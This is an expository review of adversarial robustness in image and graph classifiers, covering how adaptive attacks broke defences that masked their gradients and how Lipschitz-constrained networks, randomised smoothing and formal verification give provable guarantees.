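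*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a rounded network much like this one. An attacker can defeat it by comparing the scores of two nearby images. In the example, moving the image by 0.01 lowers the lead from 0.30 to 0.20. From this drop, the attacker can work out the slope that the rounding hid.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified three ways in which a design can hide its gradients, and developed an attack for each:

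- Non-differentiable steps, such as rounding, leave the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker runs the network unchanged to get its answer, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the troublesome step. If a preprocessing step g barely changes the image, the attacker can simply pretend that g(x) = x.
- Random steps, such as added noise, produce a different gradient on every run. A change that fools the network on one run may fail on the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs to find a change that works on most of them.
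- Long chains of repeated computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. If each of 50 repetitions halves the gradient, it ends up about a million billion times smaller. When the repetitions pull an image towards some restricted set, the attacker can search directly among images that they leave unchanged.

A saturated output can have the same effect. If a network's confidence is so high that the computer rounds its loss to zero, the gradient is zero too, and the attacker has to use the raw class scores instead.

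Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that cannot see the gradients succeeds more often than one that can.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the size of the change.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
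- A larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

None of this should happen if the attack works properly. For example, an attacker who can see the gradients can ignore them, and an attacker with no limits can replace the whole image. But a network may mask its gradients without showing any of these signs.

### Two rounds of re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed high robustness against white-box attackers, and none offered a proof. Seven defences relied on hidden gradients. New attacks within the original papers' budgets broke six of these completely and one partly. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and the seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. Several of the seven changed or randomised the input without changing the network's architecture. One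 randomised the network itself, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the attacks did not disprove the original claims about it.

Designers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, chosen to cover many different ideas, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below its published figure. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than an undefended network. All but one of the teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

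One of the thirteen designs shows what adapting an attack involves. It added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the class scores shifted too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are unusually fragile. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes a network abnormally confident, while attacks that seek the smallest change leave the image beside a boundary between classes. The detector could spot either sign, so they altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of these images. Once the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier got every image wrong.

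Another defence contained the step log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic. On a computer, it made the gradients unstable, apparently by accident. Removing the step broke the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by reading the defence's paper and code to identify the component its claimed robustness mainly depended on. They then looked for a simple loss that gradient descent could optimise, and for which a higher value always meant a stronger attack. No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, so they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

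### Activations that keep only the largest values

One of the thirteen designs masked its gradients on purpose. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaced ReLU with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1, two units have values of 3.00 and 2.99, and the next layer gives them weights of +1 and −1, so the output is 3.00. If a tiny change in the image swaps the two values, the output jumps to −3.00.

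These jumps lie so close together in the space of images that the gradient at one image gives little information about the images around it. The jumps are much rarer as the weights change, so the network can still learn. Xiao and colleagues aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to eliminate them.

One ResNet-18 tested on CIFAR-10 used an activation that kept only the top 10% of values in each layer. Under the strongest attack tested, its accuracy was 13.1% without adversarial training, compared with 0.0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 43.6% for the ReLU network. The new activation lowered clean accuracy by about four points in both cases.

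Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near ordinary images and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps. At each of 100 attack steps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the plateaus. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and to 0.16% with it. The activation had therefore made adversarial training ineffective, probably because the attack used during training could not reliably find adversarial examples for the network to learn from.

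The original paper included a black-box test, in which the attacker computed adversarial examples on a different network. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes this test as weak because the attacker could not query the target or use all of its training data. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best attacks of this type usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

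### Capsule networks

A capsule network groups its units into vectors called capsules. A capsule's length represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents the object's characteristics. Capsules in one layer predict the outputs of capsules in the next, and a routing procedure gives more weight to predictions that agree. Some early papers reported that this design made capsule networks more robust than other architectures.

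Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a capsule network and a convolutional network to almost the same clean accuracy on each of four datasets. They then measured the average ℓ2 size of the changes that four attacks needed:

| Attack | Handwritten digits: convolutional | Handwritten digits: capsule | CIFAR-10: convolutional | CIFAR-10: capsule |
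|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.40 | 1.82 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Boundary | 3.07 | 3.26 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| DeepFool | 1.07 | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Universal | 6.71 | 11.45 | 2.45 | 2.70 |

The capsule network was harder to fool on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it was easier to fool under three of the four attacks. Only the universal attack, which seeks one change that works on many images, needed larger changes against the capsule network on both datasets. Michels and colleagues concluded that neither design was clearly more robust. Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues also fooled capsule networks on traffic signs without access to the networks' gradients (*CapsAttacks*, 2019).

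The routing step could make a capsule network look more robust than it was. According to the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022), one capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, while convolutional networks kept 0%. When the attackers instead targeted the network's votes directly, by increasing the error of their unweighted average, accuracy fell to 4.83%.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

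A residual block turns an input x into x + f(x). A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) replaces a series of these blocks with an equation for the rate of change, dx/dt = f(x), which a numerical solver uses to compute the output from the input. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) reported that neural ODEs withstood both random noise and adversarial examples better than convolutional networks did.

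Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a version that should not magnify changes. It has two sets of values, x and z, which drive each other. Without the activation function and a small damping term, the equations are

dx/dt = −Wᵀz and dz/dt = Wx

Under these equations, the rate of change of |x|² + |z|² is −2(Wx)·z + 2z·(Wx), which is zero, so the combined length stays constant. Because the equations are linear, the same holds for the difference between two inputs, so a small difference at the start stays small. For the full version, the team proved that for any weights, sufficiently small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output.

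The results looked impressive. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with such a block in place of its first layer had 91.6% clean accuracy and 62.4% accuracy under twenty steps of PGD, without adversarial training. A comparable ResNet with adversarial training had 76.3% and 45.2%.

But the same team then found that their solver masked the gradients from PGD, because it adjusted its own step size and tolerated fairly large errors. The masking did not stop the Carlini–Wagner attack or an attack that uses no gradients. They concluded that the robustness of ODE-based networks comes mainly from this masking. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees that some size of change is safe, but not that the safe size reaches 8/255. The theorem also does not cover the ordinary layers that follow the block.

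### Designs outside the two main re-evaluations

Athalye and Tramèr and their colleagues tested 22 defences, none of which was a deep equilibrium model, a spiking network or VOneNet. Their work therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claims made for these designs, each of which has features that make a standard gradient attack unreliable.

A deep equilibrium model applies one layer repeatedly until the output stops changing, which solves z = f(z, x) for z. If an attacker computes the gradient by backpropagating through every repetition, it can vanish or explode. A convincing test needs to compute the gradient another way or include attacks that don't use it.

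Spiking networks send all-or-nothing pulses over time, and binarised networks restrict their weights or activations to two values. Both rely on step functions, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Engineers usually train these networks by substituting a smooth function for the step when computing gradients, and attackers can do the same. Surviving ordinary PGD, which doesn't make this substitution, is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues broke a related defence, EMPIR, which is an ensemble of networks that use different numerical precisions.

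VOneNet, announced in 2020, places a block modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex in front of a convolutional network. The block uses fixed features and adds random noise, which an attacker needs to average over. In *Robustness as Architecture* (2025), Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues consider cortex-like blocks promising but warn that their random layers can make training unstable.

### Graph networks

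A graph neural network classifies items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. An attacker can add or remove links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for these networks in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. They chose seven, mostly the best-cited defence of each type, before running any experiments. Three changed the architecture, and the others changed the graph or the training.

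All seven were less robust than their designers had reported. Most were little or no better than an undefended network, and some were worse. This was true whether the attacker changed the links before or after training, and whether the target was one item or the whole test set.

Several of these defences assumed that new attacks would resemble earlier ones. One removed links between dissimilar items, which earlier attacks had tended to add. An attacker can get round this by adding links only between similar items. Another, SVD-GCN, simplified the table of links with a matrix approximation, which discarded many of the changes that earlier attacks made and gave very unstable gradients. To attack it, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation with a smoother function that estimated which new links would survive it. In two of their comparisons, their attacks reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy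 to 24% and 9%.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A more recent image classifier, presented in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), received unusually close scrutiny. Its design was partly inspired by the small movements of the human eye. The network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour.

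Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers then make separate predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack made a network label a dog as a car, features in the intermediate layers still mostly indicated a dog. To combine the predictions, they used a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
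3. Use the third-highest remaining score for each class, in the released version.

With a plain average, an attacker could win by pushing one layer's score very high. CrossMax is designed to prevent this.

They reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack at 8/255 and without adversarial training. With adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, 5 and 9 points above the previous best. Attacks aimed at one class also tended to produce images with recognizable features of that class, which suggested that the network's gradients were meaningful.

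Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. In one check, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found the example only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss around an image showed many spikes, mainly because of the network's randomness.

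They then attacked the network in stages. The most important step was to compute adversarial examples on a copy of the network that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, and then apply them to the real one. Each row below adds to the attack in the row before it, from PGD onwards:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
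| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Using the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with a second adaptive attack lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 test images, so chance could easily shift these figures by about three points, but it could not plausibly explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

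The first version of this re-evaluation reported nearly zero robust accuracy, but its attack could exceed the perturbation limit. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output rather than from the original input. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that changes could therefore reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. The attackers acknowledged the error, and the figures above come from their corrected version.

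Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model with predictions from 54 layers. The 20% figure is less than half of the original 48%. Zhang and colleagues attacked a model trained with the public code because the larger models were not public, so their results do not directly measure the model behind the 72% claim, although that model used the same mechanisms.

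Fort also objected that some successful attacks may really change what an image shows. He showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house and another of the sea, with a short list of possible answers, and most people chose "road" and "mountain", as the network had. If people change their answer too, the altered image does not fit the usual definition of an adversarial example. But two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own changes to images were interpretable.

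### A current case: noise modelled on the brain

Researchers are still proposing designs of this kind. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, started from the observation that neurons in the cortex respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing. They measured how attacks changed the values inside a trained network, added random noise correlated in the same way as those changes to one layer, and then retrained the later layers on clean images.

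The main test used a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Under an adaptive-step version of PGD with an attack strength of 0.16, the network kept 33% accuracy with the correlated noise, 4% with uncorrelated noise of equal strength, and 0% with no noise. Adversarial training did better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at 0.1, compared with 57% for the correlated noise.

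Some of the usual signs of inflated accuracy are absent. The many-step attack did more damage than a one-step attack, which left accuracy at 50%, and more than a black-box attack, which left it at 75%. Accuracy also fell as the attacks grew stronger. But an attack on a random network needs to average over the network's randomness, and the team doesn't mention doing this in the methods section or specify whether they computed the attacked images against the noisy network or the original one. By the standard Athalye and colleagues set in 2018, the 33% may be well above the true figure.

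The comparison between types of noise is still informative, because both types faced the same attacks. Preble and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept, and acknowledge that it lowers clean accuracy and that adversarial training protects better. Their claim is much more modest than those made for most of the earlier designs.

### Whether a smaller gain survives

A design that falls short of its claimed robustness may still improve on ordinary networks. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" network kept 11% to 14% accuracy under the corrected attacks, while ordinary networks without adversarial training usually fall to zero at the same perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues agree that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness, but say that anyone who claims this needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

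Researchers have since retried one of the thirteen ideas, the error-correcting ensemble. Each class has a code word, the networks predict its individual digits, and the answer is the class whose code word best matches their predictions. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, redesigned these ensembles and tested them with adaptive attacks. They found the new ensembles more robust than ordinary ensembles of convolutional networks, and improved them further with a form of adversarial training made for the design.

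A modest gain in robustness may also be worth having if it barely reduces accuracy. Meleshin and colleagues worked on networks that rate image quality, where an attacker wants to inflate the rating. Adding a block that limits how much the network magnifies changes cut the average inflation from 0.41 to 0.29 and left the network's agreement with human ratings almost unchanged. Adversarial training stopped the inflation but noticeably reduced that agreement. In two of the four positions they tried, the block made the inflation worse.

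A broken defence may leave no benefit behind. Winners-take-all activations nearly wiped out the benefit of adversarial training, and some graph defences did worse than no defence. Measuring any remaining gain requires comparing the same network with and without the new feature, under equally strong attacks.

### What a new design has to show

Zhang and colleagues argue that, after so many failures, a new defence without a proof needs strong evidence. Testing with AutoAttack is only a starting point, since it succeeded on just 52% of CIFAR-100 images against the defence they targeted, while the adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 85%. Interpretable gradients and analogies with human vision don't count as evidence of robustness either. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients but turned out not to be very robust.

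A designer should therefore state the threat model, release the code and trained weights, and try seriously to break the design. That means attacking the complete network, averaging over any randomness, and replacing operations that block the gradient. Each attack should run until more iterations make no difference, and some attacks should use only the network's scores or final answers. Accuracy should fall to zero as the allowed perturbation grows, and if it does not, the attack is faulty. If the design includes adversarial training, the attack used in training has to be as strong as those used in testing.

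Reports of successful attacks need checking too. After making an error of their own, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to test them against the original network. This guards against mistakes in the attack code, including changes to an image that are larger than allowed.

Even a thorough evaluation cannot prove that no better attack exists. Zhang and colleagues say only three approaches have held up: adversarial training, methods that prove a bound on a network's errors, and randomised smoothing, which combines the network's answers to many noisy copies of an image.

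The 2025 NIST taxonomy lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion that have proved resilient. Vassilev and colleagues caution that all three reduce accuracy in exchange for robustness and increase the computation needed for training. They consider how to design a model that resists evasion and stays accurate an open problem.

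## Can robustness be built into a network and proved?

Designers can build networks that limit how much their scores change when the input changes, and then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the answer for a particular image. No future attack can overturn such a proof, so these networks are the strongest evidence that architecture can provide robustness. But the best of them are much less accurate than ordinary networks on large collections of photographs, and their proofs cover only small changes measured in one norm.

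Researchers usually judge these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every change within a budget. The network's true robustness is at least its certified accuracy and at most the robust accuracy measured using attacks.

### How a bound on sensitivity becomes a proof

A function F has a Lipschitz bound of L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

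|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest L for which this holds. The bars denote Euclidean length, so the size of a change is its ℓ2 norm.

A network's Lipschitz constant, the most it can magnify the distance between two inputs, is at most the product of its layers' constants. If one layer can at most double the distance and the next can at most triple it, the two together can magnify it at most sixfold. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of 1.

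The product is only an upper bound on the network's constant, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020), so designers normally work with the product. In an ordinary network the product is very large. For example, if each of twenty layers can double a distance, the product is about a million. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is.

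Suppose a network with bound L gives "cat" the highest score and "dog" the second highest. An attacker changes the image by δ, which changes the cat score by a and the dog score by b. The Lipschitz bound limits the two changes jointly:

√(a² + b²) ≤ L × |δ|

The attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering the cat score and raising the dog score by equal amounts, which shrinks the gap by √2 × L × |δ|. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

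|δ| < (gap between the two highest scores) / (L√2)

With a gap of 0.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.6/1.414, or about 0.42. If colour values run from 0 to 1, no attacker can change the answer by moving one value by 0.42, or 100 values by 0.042 each. Papers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which require gaps of about 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 when L = 1. Computing the radius takes no more work than classifying the image.

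A large gap alone does not prove that a network is robust. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap ten times larger, but it also multiplies the Lipschitz bound L by ten. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, gives an example using one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified the image with a gap of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to close that gap. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

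### Keeping every layer within the bound

Most designs use orthogonal weight matrices. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Preserving length also matters because a network that shrinks distances at every layer ends up with tiny gaps between its scores.

Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where the designer imposes the constraint. In Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, the designer imposes it by adding the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss for each weight matrix W, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. But training has to balance the penalty against the classification loss, so W usually ends up only approximately orthogonal, and the true constant may exceed 1.

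Parameterisation builds the constraint into the layer. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses a matrix computed from it, such as

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

which is orthogonal for every θ. In the 2 × 2 case, only the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ matters, and W is a rotation by that angle. Training can choose any angle, but no choice stretches the input. The price is extra computation, because each training step has to evaluate the formula for every layer and differentiate through it. Convolutions are harder still, and several methods handle them with Fourier transforms.

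The third method changes the optimiser instead of the layer. Training starts with an orthogonal W and takes only steps that keep it orthogonal. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that would stretch or shrink vectors, then multiplies W by a small rotation. The bound depends partly on the training method, since ordinary gradient descent on the same layers would break it.

Limiting every layer also restricts what the network can compute, and how much depends on the activation function. ReLU turns both −1 and −3 into 0. In an ordinary network, a later layer can compensate by magnifying the remaining differences, but a layer with a constant of 1 cannot. Brau and colleagues describe an alternative called GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups without discarding any. Networks that use it can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz bound, at least for ℓ∞ distances.

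In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that standard Lipschitz networks, which apply an activation function to each value separately, cannot represent some functions with a small ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. For ℓ2 distances, even ReLU networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a single output if they use residual blocks. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether this extends to functions with several outputs, which matter for classifying images into many classes.

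### Why the gaps need training too

Because the architecture does not determine the gaps between scores, training has to widen the gap between the correct class and its closest competitor. If M is that gap, one suitable loss for a target radius ε is

max(0, L√2 × ε − M)

For L = 1 and a radius of 108/255, the loss is positive until the correct class's score leads by 0.6. Ordinary training can keep widening the gap beyond 0.6, because magnifying all the scores keeps lowering its loss. In a network that cannot magnify its scores, a wide gap on one image may come at the expense of others. Some newer losses therefore give less weight to images whose gaps are already wide enough. Others require a wide gap only against the wrong class that currently scores highest.

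Requiring a larger radius usually lowers clean accuracy. The output of a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can't change faster than its input, so images it confidently labels "cat" must be some distance from those it confidently labels "dog". The larger the required distance, the fewer images it can classify correctly.

### LipNeXt, layer by layer

The most successful network of this type on large images is LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson presented in January 2026. It has up to two billion weights, while earlier designs seldom had more than about 100 million and improved little when made larger.

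Its main part is a stack of identical blocks, 32 of them in the published models. Each block receives a grid of positions, with a list of values, called channels, at every position. It then does the following:

1. It adds a learned number to each position. Two different images receive the same addition, so the distance between them stays the same.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, which preserves distances.
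3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, with equal shares going up, down, left and right. Values that leave one edge of the grid re-enter at the opposite edge. This only rearranges the values, so it also preserves distances.
4. It multiplies by Rᵀ, which reverses step 2, then by a second orthogonal matrix, and adds a constant to each channel.
5. It replaces three-quarters of the channels with their absolute values. This cannot increase distances, because |a| and |b| never differ by more than a and b do.

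After the last block, the network takes the Euclidean length of each channel across all positions and passes these lengths to a final classification layer. The lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them, so this step also has a constant of 1.

The shift in step 3 replaces both convolution and attention as the way positions exchange information. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution acting on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to +1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, so nothing was lost by using plain shifts. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a network without shifts had a clean accuracy of 62.2%, compared with 85.0% for the standard version. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, which was worse than shifting a quarter of them, perhaps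 because the network then lost information about where things had been.

Hu and colleagues trained the matrices with the optimiser-based method. An exact step requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. Large networks need small steps, so the first few terms of a series approximate the exponential well. The small errors add up, so the team restored exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data.

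The next table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. All have a Lipschitz bound of 1 or a known bound close to it, and they differ mainly in how they enforce it. "Generated" means the training set also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
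| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

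At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's. Two older networks, AOL and SLL, have higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at the largest radius, but much lower clean accuracy. Adding generated images helped far more than changing the architecture, raising BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points. In adversarial training, too, data contributes more than refinements to a good design.

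On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for a small radius of 36/255 and a large radius of 1, so no single network achieved both sets of results:

| Network | Weights | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
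| BRONet, generated | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the small radius, the largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights as BRONet but leads it by only half a point when BRONet's training includes generated images. LipNeXt's eight-point lead at the large radius is over LiResNet, a much smaller network. The comparison also leaves out randomised smoothing, for which a radius of 1 is a standard test.

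Making LipNeXt four times wider raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, but doubling its depth from 64 to 128 blocks did not help. The best LipNeXt's clean accuracy on ImageNet is still 20 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50, which is about 77%. A radius of 36/255 is small. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by less than 1/255, compared with up to 8/255 in the standard ℓ∞ test.

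### Why standard attention has no global bound

LipNeXt avoids attention because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each item in a sequence, such as a word or an image patch, with a weighted average of all the items. An item's weight depends on the product of its values with those of the item being replaced, so changing the input changes both the items being averaged and their weights.

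Kim and colleagues proved this with a case in which each item is a single number. If item i has the value xᵢ, its output is the average of all the xⱼ with weights proportional to exp(a × xᵢ × xⱼ), where a is a learned constant. When xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal. The rate at which the output changes as xᵢ moves away from zero is then

a × (variance of the items) + 1/N

where N is the number of items. Take a = 1 and three items with values 0, s and −s. The rate is 1 for s = 1, about 67 for s = 10 and about 6,667 for s = 100. The variance can be as large as one likes, so no single L works for every input.

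Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, but the constant depends on the permitted range. Kim and colleagues proposed computing the attention weights from the squared distance between items instead of their dot product. With one further restriction on the weight matrices, this version has a finite bound for all inputs, but the ℓ2 bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence length.

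Later designs changed more of the transformer. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), LipsFormer, from 2023, compares items by the angle between them and replaces the normalisation layers and the connections that skip over blocks. But LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training, so its bound can grow. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues constrained the weight matrices throughout the training of language models with 145 million weights. A model with a bound below 10 predicted internet text with 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Another constrained model matched the 39.4%, but its bound was 10²⁶⁴, which is far too large for a useful certificate.

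The bound of 10²⁶⁴ probably greatly exaggerates the model's sensitivity, because it is the product of the worst cases of many layers, and real inputs may never come near them. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. The constrained model may therefore be fairly stable, even though this method can't prove it.

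Another approach makes each layer a small step downhill on a bowl-shaped surface. For the one-dimensional bowl cx²/2, a step of size τ takes x to (1 − τc)x, which moves no two points further apart if τ is at most 2/c. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) describes a transformer whose attention layers and ordinary layers are both built from steps of this kind. When only the item being processed changes, the output moves no further than that item does. Changes to the other items alone also have a limited effect, but that limit depends on the range of inputs and the number of layers.

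Furuya and colleagues also proved that such transformers can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same limits. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training might still fail to find them. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate without constraining the architecture. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. Changing the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot change by more than a calculable amount.

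If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the two most common classes win shares p₁ and p₂ of the vote, then the certified ℓ2 radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the vote into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is another Lipschitz certificate. After conversion by Φ⁻¹, each class's share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whichever network is used.

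The true shares are unknown, so the method estimates them from a sample. If 10,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident, but never certain, that the label's true share is above 99.93%. Hu and colleagues report that certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network, and that researchers usually accept a risk of up to 0.1% that a certificate is wrong. Certification takes so much computation that most studies test at most 1,000 images.

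Larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote but hides more of the image. This trade-off is severe for ℓ∞ changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius would require more than 99.9% of the noisy copies to agree. A photograph with 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, so the same ℓ∞ budget requires seven times as much noise, which would hide the picture.

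In 2020, Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues published separate theorems showing that this problem persists for broad classes of noise. The ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify from the votes alone shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. The theorems apply only to smoothing, so other ways of proving ℓ∞ robustness may still work.

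### Formal verification

A verifier takes a trained network, an image and a radius, and tries to prove that no change within the radius alters the answer. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or an adversarial example. In a ReLU network, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the network is linear as long as no unit switches between the two. A verifier could therefore check every combination of these states separately, but 30 units whose state is uncertain already give about a billion combinations.

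Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Particular networks may still be easy to verify, but others may be robust without anyone being able to find a proof in practice.

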